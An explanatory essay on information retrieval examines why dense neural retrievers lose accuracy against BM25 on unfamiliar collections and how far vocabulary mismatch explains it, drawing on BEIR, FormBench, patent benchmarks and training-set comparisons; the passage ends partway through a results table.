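# Why Neural Retrievers Lose Accuracy on Unfamiliar Text, and How Far Vocabulary Explains It

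## What do BM25 and dense retrievers do, and what does vocabulary mismatch mean?

Text retrieval is the task of finding the few texts in a large collection that answer a query. Web search engines do this, as do question-answering systems that look up passages before composing an answer. In *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) formally define the task as scoring each of the m texts in a collection for relevance to a query and returning the n best in order. The texts can be sentences, passages or whole documents, and much of the research uses passages of about a paragraph.

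The older way to compute the score is to count the words that the query and passage share. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, is the standard version and needs no labelled examples. A dense retriever, the newer approach, uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into a list of numbers (a vector), then ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. It needs labelled examples, usually many thousands of queries paired with passages that answer them. A dense retriever usually beats BM25 on tests that resemble its training data, but on text from a distant field it often loses much of that lead and sometimes ranks passages worse than BM25 does.

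Vocabulary is an obvious possible cause of the accuracy loss, since medical or financial text is full of words that are rare elsewhere. Testing this explanation requires knowing how each method handles words. It also requires separating two different problems that researchers both call "vocabulary mismatch".

### How BM25 scores a passage

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Complement Lexical Retrieval Model with Semantic Residual Embeddings*, give the formula in a common form. With the usual choice of word weight, it reads:

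score(q, d) = sum, over every word t that occurs in both q and d, of idf(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

A query word that is missing from the passage adds nothing. Each word that is present adds the product of two things.

The first is its inverse document frequency, idf(t) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain t. Rarer words get larger weights.

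The second is a fraction based on the term frequency tf, the number of times t occurs in the passage. The fraction grows with each repetition but never reaches 1, so a fifth mention adds less than the first, and no word can contribute more than its idf. The constant k₁ controls how quickly the gain from repetition shrinks. The part in the inner brackets is length normalisation, where |d| is the length of the passage and L is the average length in the collection. A passage longer than average scores less for each match, because long texts repeat words anyway. The constant b, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this correction. Typical values are 1.2 to 2 for k₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for b, though they vary with the collection. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, settled on 0.9 and 0.4 for Wikipedia.

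Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Suppose the query is "statin muscle pain", the collection holds 10,000 passages with an average length of ten words, k₁ is 1.2 and b is 0.75. Two of the passages are:

- **A** (10 words): "Statin users often report muscle pain in the first month."
- **B** (20 words): "Muscle pain after hard exercise is common, and most pain fades within a few days without any treatment at all."

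A is of average length, so its bracket equals 1, and a word that occurs once gets the fraction 1 / (1 + 1.2) = 0.45. B is twice the average length, so its bracket equals 1.75. In B, "muscle" occurs once and gets 1 / (1 + 2.1) = 0.32, and "pain" occurs twice and gets 2 / (2 + 2.1) = 0.49.

| Query word | Passages containing it | idf | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| statin | 10 | 6.86 | 3.12 | 0 |
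| muscle | 200 | 3.89 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| pain | 400 | 3.18 | 1.44 | 1.55 |
| Total | | | 6.33 | 2.80 |

A scores much higher, and almost half of its score comes from the single word "statin". If we move both passages into a collection of 10,000 passages about cholesterol drugs, where 4,000 contain "statin" and the other counts stay the same, the idf of "statin" falls from 6.86 to 0.41. Its contribution to A falls from 3.12 to 0.18, and A's total drops to 3.40. The lower weight makes sense because the word hardly distinguishes one passage from another in this collection. BM25 calculates the new weight from word counts in the new collection, without any retraining.

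### How a dense retriever scores a passage

Karpukhin and colleagues built the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which later work has widely copied, and its steps are fairly typical of dense retrievers.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into subword tokens, using a fixed list of word pieces. It keeps common words whole but splits a rare one, such as "atorvastatin" (a statin), into several fragments, most of which also appear in unrelated words. A dense retriever can therefore always process an unfamiliar word, but the fragments may not give it a useful representation of that word.

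The tokens then go through an encoder. DPR's encoder is BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on general text by hiding words and having the network predict them. Each layer of BERT recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens around it. DPR keeps only the final 768-number vector for a special marker in front of the text, while Gao and colleagues average the token vectors. In both cases, all the information the ranking can use about a hundred-word passage has to fit into one vector of fixed size.

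The score is the inner product of the query vector and the passage vector, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Karpukhin and colleagues chose it over more expressive ways to compare two texts because a passage's vector does not depend on the query. An engineer can therefore encode the whole collection in advance (21 million passages, in their case), store the vectors in an index, and encode only the question when it arrives.

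None of this ranks passages well until the encoders have been through contrastive training. Each training example has a question q, a passage p⁺ that answers it, and several passages p⁻ that don't, which researchers call negatives. Training adjusts the encoders to reduce the loss

L = −ln( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / [exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + sum of exp(sim(q, p⁻)) over the negatives] )

where sim is the inner product. If the right passage scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Push the right passage up to 4 and the loss falls to 0.07. What counts is the margin over the negatives, so the choice of negatives largely determines which distinctions the encoders pick up. DPR trains on batches of 128 questions, and the answer passages of the other 127 serve as free negatives for each one. Karpukhin and colleagues add one harder negative per question, a passage that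 BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. An encoder that merely rewarded shared words would do badly on those.

Unlike BM25 in the statin example, a dense retriever has no table of idf values. How much the word "statin" moves a passage's vector depends on the encoder's parameters, which are fixed once training ends. When the model is applied to the cholesterol collection, it computes new passage vectors with the old parameters, without using N or n. Each word therefore keeps whatever importance training gave it, or failed to give it.

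The encoder may already have learned something about a word that its labelled examples lacked, because the word may have appeared in BERT's pretraining text. Pretraining clearly helps a lot, since DPR beat BM25 on development questions from its own training source after only 1,000 labelled examples. But pretraining trains the model to predict hidden words, which is a different skill from telling a relevant passage from an irrelevant one. Mitra and Craswell, in *Neural Models for Information Retrieval* (2017), thought that a model which matches texts by their vectors was unlikely to represent a rare term well, and Mitra made a similar point in *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020). The 2017 remark predates BERT, so it is only a reason to check whether BERT-based retrievers have this problem.

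### Other neural designs

Three other designs come up often in comparisons with dense retrievers, and they differ mainly in how much information about individual words they keep.

A learned sparse retriever gives every word in its vocabulary a weight, usually zero, and still ranks text by matching words. SPLADE is the best-known example. Zhao and colleagues point out that it can give weight to words the text does not contain, so a passage about villains may also match a search for "bad guy".

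A late-interaction retriever such as ColBERT keeps one vector per token. For each query token, it finds the most similar passage token, then adds up these similarities. Storing a vector for every token makes the index much larger.

A re-ranking model, or cross-encoder, takes the query and one passage as a single input, so every query token can interact with every passage token. Its scores cannot be computed in advance, which makes it too slow to run over millions of passages. In practice it reorders a shortlist from a faster retriever, so it cannot recover a relevant passage that the retriever left out.

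### The usual training sets and scores

Most of the retrievers in this literature learned from one of two collections.

The larger is MS MARCO (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), which contains 1,010,916 questions sampled from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, such as "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". For each question, Bing supplied about ten passages from web pages, and human editors wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used. The pooled passages form a collection of 8,841,823. The editors' marks serve as relevance labels and provide about half a million question-passage pairs for training.

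The labels are known to be incomplete. Editors saw only the passages Bing had found, and they did not have to mark every useful one. Most questions therefore have a single labelled passage, and a retriever gets no credit for returning a different passage that also answers the question well.

Natural Questions comes from Google and also consists of real search queries, so both collections contain what the general public types into a general search engine. Annotators marked the answers as spans of text in Wikipedia articles. Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR on 58,880 of these questions, tested it on 3,610, and split Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each.

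MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, with a query scoring 0 if the top ten results contain no relevant passage. Top-20 accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the first twenty passages contains the answer. This measure is lenient because a passage can contain the right name or date by accident. On Natural Questions, DPR's top-20 accuracy was 78.4 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for BM25.

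The third, nDCG@10, can handle degrees of relevance. A passage with relevance grade g at rank i earns (2^g − 1) / log₂(i + 1). The score is the sum over the first ten results, divided by the sum that a perfect ordering would earn, so it runs from 0 to 1. (Many papers multiply these scores by 100.)

Suppose a query has exactly one relevant passage, with grade 1. If a retriever ranks it third, the query's nDCG@10 is 0.50 and its reciprocal rank, also cut off at 10, is 0.33. If the passage slips to twelfth, both scores fall to 0, but the query still counts as a success under top-20 accuracy. A retriever can therefore look considerably better on one metric than on another simply because the metrics treat rank differently.

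### Two problems with one name

In its older sense, vocabulary mismatch means that people choose different words for the same thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20.

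The same four researchers had published similar experiments in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). In one, 48 secretarial and high-school students wrote instructions telling a typist how to make corrections that an author had marked on a text. The chance that two students used the same main verb for a particular correction was 0.08. When students were given the same sort of correction twice, they repeated their own verb only 34 percent of the time. They also used the same verb for different kinds of correction. They used "change" 60 times for replacing text, 30 times for inserting it and 22 times for deleting it.

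These figures are for single words naming single things. A query usually has several words and a passage may have a hundred, so the chance that they share at least one is much higher than one in five. The experiments show why word matching misses relevant texts, but not how often BM25 does so.

Suppose the statin example had a third passage, "Myalgia is a frequent complaint among patients who take atorvastatin." Myalgia is the medical word for muscle pain, so the passage is about exactly what the user wants. But its BM25 score is zero because it contains none of the three query words. This is query-passage mismatch, in which the query and its relevant passage use different words for the same thing.

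Dense retrieval was supposed to fix vocabulary mismatch. Onal, Altingovde and colleagues (2016), in *Getting Started with Neural Models for Semantic Matching in Web Search*, called the mismatch a long-standing problem that semantic matching promised to solve. Karpukhin and colleagues begin their case for DPR with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". BM25 can match "lord" and "rings", but those words also appear in other passages about the trilogy, and it can't match "bad guy" to "villain". A dense retriever can place those two terms close together. Gao and colleagues gave the same reason for neural retrieval, but also worried that a single vector loses the word-by-word detail that accurate ranking needs.

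The newer sense compares two collections. In *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022) call the collection that supplies the training examples the source and the one that supplies the test the target. The test is zero-shot if the model got labelled examples from the source but none from the target, which is a looser use of the term than in some other parts of machine learning. Among other things, they measured how much the frequent words of the source and target overlap. There is a training-target vocabulary gap when the target uses words that the source lacks, or uses shared words at very different rates.

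If the query for the myalgia passage is changed to "atorvastatin myalgia", both query words occur in the passage. Both are probably rare in the collection, so BM25 gives the passage a high score. But if the dense retriever was trained on everyday web questions that contained neither word, it may well prefer some other passage about drugs and side effects, because its vectors for the query and the passage depend on fragments of two words that no labelled example taught it to match. The mismatch here is between the passage and the training data, not between the query and the passage, so it doesn't affect BM25, which has no training data.

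The two problems can also occur together. A dense retriever learns to connect "muscle pain" with "myalgia" from pretraining and from its labelled pairs, so it may well be weakest on the specialist synonyms that BM25 also handles worst, and both methods can fail on such a query. But query-passage mismatch cannot explain why BM25 does better than a dense retriever on a given query. The query and the relevant passage must have shared words, because otherwise BM25 would have given the passage a score of zero.

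## How much do neural retrievers lose outside their training corpus, and where does BM25 still win?

Until 2021, researchers mostly tested neural retrievers on held-out queries from the collection used for training. A model trained on MS MARCO usually beat BM25 by a wide margin on other MS MARCO queries, but that result gave little idea of how well it would rank medical abstracts or answers to financial questions. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark to test this.

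BEIR combines 18 existing English test sets that cover nine kinds of task. The queries include ordinary questions, claims that need evidence, titles of papers whose citations the system must predict, and forum questions that may have a duplicate. The texts include Wikipedia articles, news stories, tweets and scientific abstracts. The smallest collection has 3,633 documents and the largest almost 15 million.

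Thakur and colleagues tested ten systems on all 18 datasets. Every test was zero-shot except DPR on Natural Questions, which was part of DPR's training data. GenQ, another of the ten, was trained on machine-written queries for each target dataset. Most of the neural systems had been trained on MS MARCO, so they report MS MARCO scores separately and leave them out of the zero-shot comparison.

### What BEIR found in 2021

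How much accuracy a model loses on a new collection is hard to measure because raw nDCG@10 scores are not comparable across test sets. BM25 scores 0.789 on one BEIR set and 0.158 on another, though it was trained on neither. The sets differ in how hard the queries are and in how many passages count as relevant, which ranges from about one per query to almost 500. The cleanest measure would compare two copies of a model, one trained on the target collection and one not. BEIR has no such pairs, so Thakur and colleagues use BM25 as the baseline and measure how far each system scores above or below it.

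| System | Type | MS MARCO | BioASQ | FiQA | Average relative to BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 0.228 | 0.465 | 0.236 | |
| DPR | Dense | 0.177 | 0.127 | 0.112 | −47.7% |
| ANCE | Dense | 0.388 | 0.306 | 0.295 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B | Dense | 0.408 | 0.383 | 0.300 | −2.8% |
| ColBERT | Late interaction | 0.401 | 0.474 | 0.317 | +2.5% |
| BM25 plus re-ranker | Cross-encoder | 0.413 | 0.523 | 0.347 | +11% |

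ANCE and TAS-B are dense retrievers with more elaborate training than DPR. During training, ANCE repeatedly searches the collection for wrong passages that it currently ranks highly and uses them as negatives. TAS-B is trained partly to reproduce the scores of a cross-encoder and a ColBERT model.

TAS-B scores 79 percent higher than BM25 on MS MARCO but 18 percent lower on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. On average over the 18 sets, it scores slightly lower than BM25, which needs no training. ColBERT and the re-ranker, which compare individual tokens, do better. The re-ranker beats BM25 on 16 of the 18 sets, and ColBERT beats BM25 on nine.

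Results on individual datasets differ a lot from the average, though. TAS-B beats BM25 on eight sets and loses on ten. Both TAS-B and ANCE beat BM25 on FiQA, a set of financial questions. Finance has its own specialist vocabulary, so this suggests that such vocabulary alone isn't enough to make a dense retriever do badly.

Collection size does not predict very well which retriever wins. Thakur and colleagues mention earlier evidence that small collections favour dense retrieval, which would fit the results on FiQA (57,638 passages) and BioASQ (14.9 million). But BM25 also beats TAS-B on two scientific sets with about 5,000 and 26,000 documents, and loses to it on a set of 4.6 million Wikipedia entries. TAS-B may do better on FiQA because finance is closer than biomedicine to what people ask Bing about.

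DPR is the only dense retriever here that was not trained on MS MARCO. Thakur and colleagues used a version trained on Natural Questions and three other question-answering datasets. In the benchmark, it beats BM25 only on Natural Questions, 0.474 to 0.329. It loses to BM25 on MS MARCO, where TAS-B easily beats BM25. So how well a single-vector model does on a test set can depend on where its labelled training examples came from.

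Transfer from MS MARCO to Natural Questions works much better than the reverse. TAS-B had no labelled examples from Natural Questions, yet it scores 0.463 there, almost level with DPR. Both collections come from web search, so the shift between them may be small. MS MARCO also supplies about four times as many training pairs, and TAS-B has the stronger training method. DPR's −47.7 percent therefore reflects an early model trained on a narrower source, and I would not read it as typical of neural retrievers outside their training corpus.

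ANCE and TAS-B both took their labelled examples from MS MARCO, so the mismatch in vocabulary between those examples and any given target is the same for both. Yet on TREC-COVID, a set of questions about coronavirus research, ANCE scores 0.654 and TAS-B 0.481. TAS-B's top ten documents there have a median length of ten words, against 160 for ANCE. Thakur and colleagues trace this preference for short documents to the loss function, and the difference between the two models remained after they judged the passages that the original annotators had missed. The models also start from different pretrained encoders, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a difference of 17 points (a point being 0.01 of nDCG@10) on the same target is a reason not to blame every bad score on unfamiliar words.

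### What has changed by 2026

The 2021 scores are now out of date. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) tested 33 retrievers under one setup, using their public files as released, without tuning them for individual datasets. The tests covered the 14 publicly available BEIR datasets and LoTTE, a benchmark of specialised topics from the StackExchange forums. LoTTE is scored by success@5, the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the first five results.

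| Retriever | Type | BEIR average, nDCG@10 | LoTTE, success@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Dense | 0.251 | 0.279 |
| ANCE | Dense | 0.399 | 0.567 |
| BM25 | Word matching | 0.427 | 0.477 |
| TAS-B | Dense | 0.427 | 0.572 |
| ColBERTv2 | Late interaction | 0.490 | 0.675 |
| SPLADE-v3 | Learned sparse | 0.508 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Dense | 0.529 | 0.689 |
| GTE-large v1.5 | Dense | 0.587 | 0.794 |
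| NV-Embed-v2 | Dense | 0.612 | 0.876 |

NV-Embed-v2, adapted from a seven-billion-parameter language model, scores 18.5 points higher than BM25 on BEIR and beats it on 13 of the 14 datasets. The exception is Touché, a set of debate questions on which BM25 beats all 32 of the other retrievers compared. Only seven of those 32 have a lower BEIR average than BM25, and most of the seven are old.

TAS-B now ties with BM25 where it used to trail, although the model has not changed. The newer average covers 14 datasets and leaves out the four that are not public, which include BioASQ. BM25 was ahead of TAS-B on three of those four in the 2021 scores, so leaving them out slightly favours TAS-B. TAS-B does better still on LoTTE, where it beats BM25 by almost ten points of success@5 on forum topics that Velev and Spitz describe as often rare or specialised. A dense retriever from 2021 trained on labelled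 web search data can evidently cope with some specialist text.

Some of the older losses may also be partly due to parameter settings. DeepCT is a learned sparse retriever that uses BERT to predict how important each word in a passage is, then ranks with the BM25 formula. It scored 27.9 percent below BM25 in BEIR, but Velev and Spitz got an average of 0.375, only 12 percent below BM25. They think the improvement came from using the constants k₁ and b recommended for DeepCT, where Thakur and colleagues had used defaults meant for ordinary BM25 in BEIR. DeepCT still loses, so word weights learned on MS MARCO may well transfer poorly, but the gap is less than half the size BEIR reported.

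### How many of these scores are still zero-shot?

In 2021 it was easy to know what data a retriever had been trained on. TAS-B, for example, was trained only on labelled queries from MS MARCO. Many recent models are trained on large mixtures of datasets, and if the mixture included material from the test, a score of 0.612 no longer measures accuracy on unfamiliar text alone.

Training on BEIR itself is the most direct way for a model's BEIR score to stop being zero-shot. Seven of the benchmark's 18 datasets come with training examples, which a developer can legitimately add to the model's training data. The test queries remain unseen, but the model has been trained on the same kind of query over the same collection. Velev and Spitz tested a copy of RetroMAE that its developers had fine-tuned on BEIR datasets, so its average of 0.469 is not directly comparable with TAS-B's 0.427.

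COCO-DR's developers continued its pretraining on the target collections, without any queries or relevance labels. This still counts as zero-shot by the definition that Ren and colleagues use. But the words in those collections are no longer new to the model, which matters a great deal when judging how much of the accuracy loss comes from unfamiliar vocabulary.

The third route is contamination in the narrower sense, where test queries, answers or passages unintentionally end up in a model's training text. BEIR has been public since 2021, and much of its text comes from Wikipedia and other websites that language model developers routinely collect. A retriever built on such a model may have been trained on a BEIR passage many times before its retrieval training began.

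The scores from Velev and Spitz allow a rough check on the first route. Six of their 14 sets have training examples. On those six, NV-Embed-v2 averages 0.711 and BM25 0.471, a lead of 24 points. On the other eight, they average 0.539 and 0.395, and the lead shrinks to 14 points. We would expect this if training on matching data accounts for part of NV-Embed-v2's score.

This is weak evidence, however, because TAS-B shows a milder version of the same pattern without having been trained on any of these sets. It is three points ahead of BM25 on the six sets and two points behind on the eight. The six sets probably suit neural retrievers for other reasons as well. The other eight may not all be new to a recent model, either. One of them, Climate-FEVER, uses almost exactly the same 5.4 million Wikipedia articles as FEVER, which does have training examples.

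SPLADE-v3 and ColBERTv2 show better how a model performs on an unfamiliar collection, since both took their labelled queries from MS MARCO. SPLADE-v3 leads BM25 by about eight points and ColBERTv2 by about six. So neural models trained on web search can beat BM25 on average, although the dense retrievers of 2021 did not. But neither model is a dense retriever, and the dense retrievers at the top of the table had the broadest training.

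### A new test on chemical patents

A benchmark with newly written queries avoids part of this problem, because no model can have been trained on them. *FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) builds one from US patents on formulations, which are mixtures such as paints, adhesives, cosmetics and drugs. BM25 beats every untuned neural model tested on it.

The test questions come from 590,247 patents, whose descriptions were split into about 3.1 million passages of up to 6,000 characters. A language model marked the materials, processes, properties and other entities in each passage. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, received a passage along with two others that shared some of its entities, and wrote a question answerable only from the first. A third model then tried to pick out the original passage from the three, and the question was kept only if it succeeded. This left 55,352 questions,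 of which 5,459 form the test.

The labels look reasonably sound. Four formulation scientists who had not helped build the benchmark ranked the original passage first in 93 percent of their judgements. But they saw only three passages at a time, so an unlabelled passage elsewhere in the collection might answer the same question equally well, as in MS MARCO.

There are two versions of the collection, each with about a million passages. They share the same questions and the same correct passages, and differ only in the wrong ones:

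- **The random collection** takes its wrong passages from randomly chosen patents on formulations, so a question about a coating competes with text about food emulsifiers and rubber.
- **The structured collection** includes every passage of the patent that holds the answer, and fills the remaining space with complete patents from the same broad areas of chemistry.

| Retriever, without tuning on FormBench | Random | Structured |
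|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.467 | 0.375 |
| ChEmbed-prog (trained on chemistry papers) | 0.288 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.265 | 0.232 |
| GTE-large v1.5 | 0.242 | 0.206 |
| Nomic Embed v1.5 | 0.166 | 0.148 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.213 | 0.009 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.199 | 0.008 |
| Voyage-4-large | 0.183 | 0.006 |
| Voyage-3.5 | 0.053 | 0.003 |

The open models in this table are not weak ones. Qwen3, GTE and Nomic all beat BM25 on BEIR by at least ten points in the tests of Velev and Spitz, and here they lose to it by at least 14. Familiarity with the general field does not rescue a model either. ChEmbed-prog is the best of the untuned models but still trails BM25 by 13 points, and four encoders pretrained on patents score between 0.067 and 0.178 on the structured collection. (Venugopal and colleagues also tuned some models on FormBench questions, with much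 better results.)

Some of BM25's lead comes from how the questions were written. A language model that writes a question while looking at a passage tends to borrow the passage's words, even when told not to quote it, and this directly helps BM25. When another model reworded 1,500 of the questions so that they shared far fewer words with their passages, BM25 fell to 0.085 on the structured collection, below untuned Qwen3 at 0.123. FormBench is therefore good evidence that BM25 wins when a technical question uses the same terms as its answer, but it provides little evidence of how often real chemists ask such questions.

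### Are the near-zero scores believable?

The commercial models raise a separate problem. They are widely used, but a score of 0.009 means that the right passage is almost never in the first ten results. OpenAI's larger model can retrieve chemistry text, since it scores 0.780 on a different set of questions about chemistry papers, close to Nomic and Qwen3.

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call geometric collapse. They argue that because these passages are all about chemical formulations, a general-purpose model gives them nearly identical vectors and so cannot reliably tell them apart. As evidence, they took the 100 passages most similar to each query and measured how much the similarity fell from the first to the hundredth. The average fall was 0.096 for OpenAI's larger model and between 0.177 and 0.206 for models tuned on FormBench.

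This explanation has some support. The commercial models did about as well as the open ones when only a hundredth of the random wrong passages were kept, and the accuracy of most commercial models fell faster as the collection grew. We would expect this from models that struggle to tell similar passages apart. But a narrow range of similarities does not by itself produce a bad ranking, because halving every difference in similarity would leave the passages in the same order. The ranking depends on whether the right passage still scores even slightly higher than the wrong ones, and the spread doesn't measure that.

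Truncation is an unlikely culprit. If a commercial service had cut off the end of long passages, the answer might have vanished from some of the vectors. But the correct passages are identical in the two collections, and so are the questions. The same model that scores 0.009 on one scores 0.213 on the other, so it must be able to read enough of them. A badly chosen instruction or input setting runs into the same objection, unless the authors changed it between runs. (Such settings can matter. Velev and Spitz scored one model nine points below its published BEIR average, and blame mainly the wording of the instruction.)

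So the cause must be either the wrong passages or something else that went differently in the structured run. The wrong passages don't look different enough to me to be the cause. All questions search one shared structured collection, which still spans every area of chemistry in the benchmark because the questions come from all of them. The clearest change for any one question is that the collection now includes the other passages from the same patent, and the average patent has only about five.

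Recall at 100, the share of relevant passages that appear in the first hundred results, fell from 59 percent on the random collection to 56 percent on the structured one for GTE-large. For OpenAI's larger model, it fell from 57 percent to 4 percent. A dense retriever scores each passage independently, so the right passage kept its old score. For about half of all questions, at least a hundred newly added passages would have had to overtake it in OpenAI's ranking, while having little effect on GTE's.

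An indexing error could produce the same numbers. If a program stores the passage vectors in one order and reads the passage names from a list in a slightly different order, the model might find the right vector, but the program would report the name of a neighbouring passage and mark it wrong. The error would not change the measurements of spread, because they use only the similarities.

The published examples are only weak evidence of this. Venugopal and colleagues print five questions, each with the top result from OpenAI's larger model. In one, about corrosion in car coolants, the correct patent is number 12,215,272 and the top result is number 12,215,273, a patent on brine for oil wells. In another, about scuff-resistant paint, the top result is nine patent numbers away from the correct one. In a third, the top result is the passage just before the correct one in the same patent. It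 is odd for three of five wrong results to be numbered so close to the correct ones in a collection of a million passages.

This could have innocent explanations, since patents with nearby numbers can cover related subjects and two passages from one patent naturally resemble each other. A single constant shift also would not fit all three cases, because two of the results come after the correct passage and one comes before it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter until the authors release the data and code, which they plan to do when a peer-reviewed venue publishes the paper. For now, the comparison between BM25 and the open models deserves much more weight than the near-zero scores.

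### Patents that cite across technologies

Two other patent benchmarks report a large "out-of-domain" loss, but their numbers don't add to the evidence above because they measure something else.

In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) tested 22 neural models and BM25 on 113,148 patents for assistive technology, such as devices for people with impaired hearing or mobility. Each query is a patent, and the relevant documents are the patents it cites. The authors call a citation in-domain if both patents belong to the same broad class, and out-of-domain if they don't, as when a mobility patent cites a vision patent. At one point they describe the out-of-domain queries as having relevant documents outside the training split, but their definition does not depend on training, and the models in this comparison had not been trained on the collection.

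The earlier benchmark, *DAPFAM* (Ayaou, Cavallucci and Chibane, 2025), uses a similar split. It has 1,247 query patents and 45,336 candidates, and a cited patent counts as out-of-domain if it shares no technology code with the query. Ayaou and colleagues compared BM25 with one dense retriever and scored the first hundred results instead of the first ten.

| Benchmark | Retriever | Same technology | Different technology | Fall |
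|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney, nDCG@10 | BM25 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 63% |
| | Best dense model | 0.188 | 0.082 | 56% |
| Ayaou and colleagues, nDCG@100 | BM25 | 0.328 | 0.059 | 82% |
| | Dense | 0.384 | 0.059 | 85% |

BM25's accuracy drops about as much as the dense models' does, even though BM25 has no training data. A vocabulary gap between training and target text therefore cannot be the main reason for the drop. A more likely reason is that patents in different fields describe a shared idea in different words (query-passage mismatch) or share only one component out of many.

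Ayaou and colleagues conclude instead that BM25 is more stable across technologies, because it keeps 18 percent of its score while the dense retriever keeps 15 percent. I don't think a difference that small supports much, and the order reverses in the newer benchmark, where the best dense model keeps 44 percent and BM25 keeps 37 percent. The older benchmark does show that the dense retriever's lead disappears on citations between fields.

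The results of Yousefiramandi and Cooney are more useful for the question of where BM25 wins, because on their patents it mostly doesn't. Twelve of the 18 single-vector models have a higher average than BM25. One of them is Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which Venugopal and colleagues and Velev and Spitz tested too:

| Test | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| BEIR, 14 public sets | 0.427 | 0.529 |
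| Assistive-technology patents (title, abstract and claims) | 0.153 | 0.167 |
| FormBench, structured | 0.375 | 0.232 |

The model is ahead on one collection of patents and far behind on the other. Patents on chemical formulations probably contain more rare names than patents on wheelchairs and hearing aids, which would fit the vocabulary explanation. But the queries also differ. In one benchmark the query is a whole patent and the relevant documents are its citations, while in the other the query is a short question that a language model wrote from the passage to be retrieved.

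## Does shared vocabulary between training and target text predict how well a retriever transfers?

The two patent benchmarks differ in both their words and their questions, as do most pairs of collections. But if unfamiliar words are the reason a dense retriever loses accuracy, it should do better on targets whose vocabulary resembles its training text. Tests of this prediction usually measure resemblance with weighted Jaccard similarity.

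### Measuring shared vocabulary

Let S_k be word k's share of all the word occurrences in the source, and T_k its share in the target. The similarity is

J(S, T) = sum of min(S_k, T_k) / sum of max(S_k, T_k)

where both sums run over every word that occurs in either collection. It is 1 if every word is equally frequent in both, and 0 if they have no word in common. Here is the calculation for two collections that use five different words each:

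| Word | Source | Target | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| muscle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| doctor | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| cost | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| statin | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| myalgia | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| dose | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The similarity is 0.50 / 1.50, or 0.33, even though the two collections have half their word use in common. This is because when the smaller values add up to m, the larger ones always add up to 2 − m.

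Frequent words dominate the result, which makes it hard to use it to test an explanation based on rare words. In the earlier BM25 example, "statin" occurred in 10 of 10,000 ten-word passages, so it made up about one in 10,000 words. If a source never used the word, the result would be only about 0.0001 lower, even though the word supplied almost half of the right passage's BM25 score.

Thakur and colleagues calculated weighted Jaccard similarity for every pair of datasets in BEIR. Vocabulary overlap between different fields was rather low, which they took as a sign that the benchmark is diverse. These scores compare only the texts, so they do not show whether low overlap goes with poor retrieval.

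In *COCO-DR*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2022) examined retrieval scores alongside vocabulary similarity. MS MARCO's documents were on average 34.6 percent similar to those of the BEIR tasks, so roughly half of their word use coincides. ANCE, the dense retriever from the BEIR comparison, did much worse than BM25 on the tasks least similar to MS MARCO.

However, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the mix of question types instead of words. They also measured ANCE's performance relative to BM25, which can change because BM25 does unusually well on the target text, for example when questions repeat words from their answers.

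### One model, several training sets

In the main study of this question, Ren and colleagues trained the same model, RocketQAv2, on different data. RocketQAv2 is a dense retriever trained jointly with a cross-encoder. The training queries came from MS MARCO, Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA, SearchQA and HotpotQA. TriviaQA and SearchQA contain quiz questions, while most HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. The six target datasets cover science, finance, biomedicine, duplicate questions and debate.

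These are the MRR@10 scores, multiplied by 100. NQ appears twice because the study used two versions of it, paired with different passages.

| Training queries | Training passages | SciDocs | SciFact | FiQA | BioASQ | Quora | ArguAna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | MS MARCO | 23.7 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 70.0 | 20.1 | 37.4 |
| SearchQA | Wikipedia | 22.3 | 44.1 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 66.2 | 15.8 | 31.4 |
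| TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 23.1 | 43.9 | 18.4 | 23.9 | 62.5 | 15.4 | 31.2 |
| NQ | Wikipedia | 24.0 | 29.8 | 24.1 | 23.9 | 71.7 | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| NQ | MS MARCO | 20.0 | 33.7 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 72.0 | 11.3 | 29.2 |
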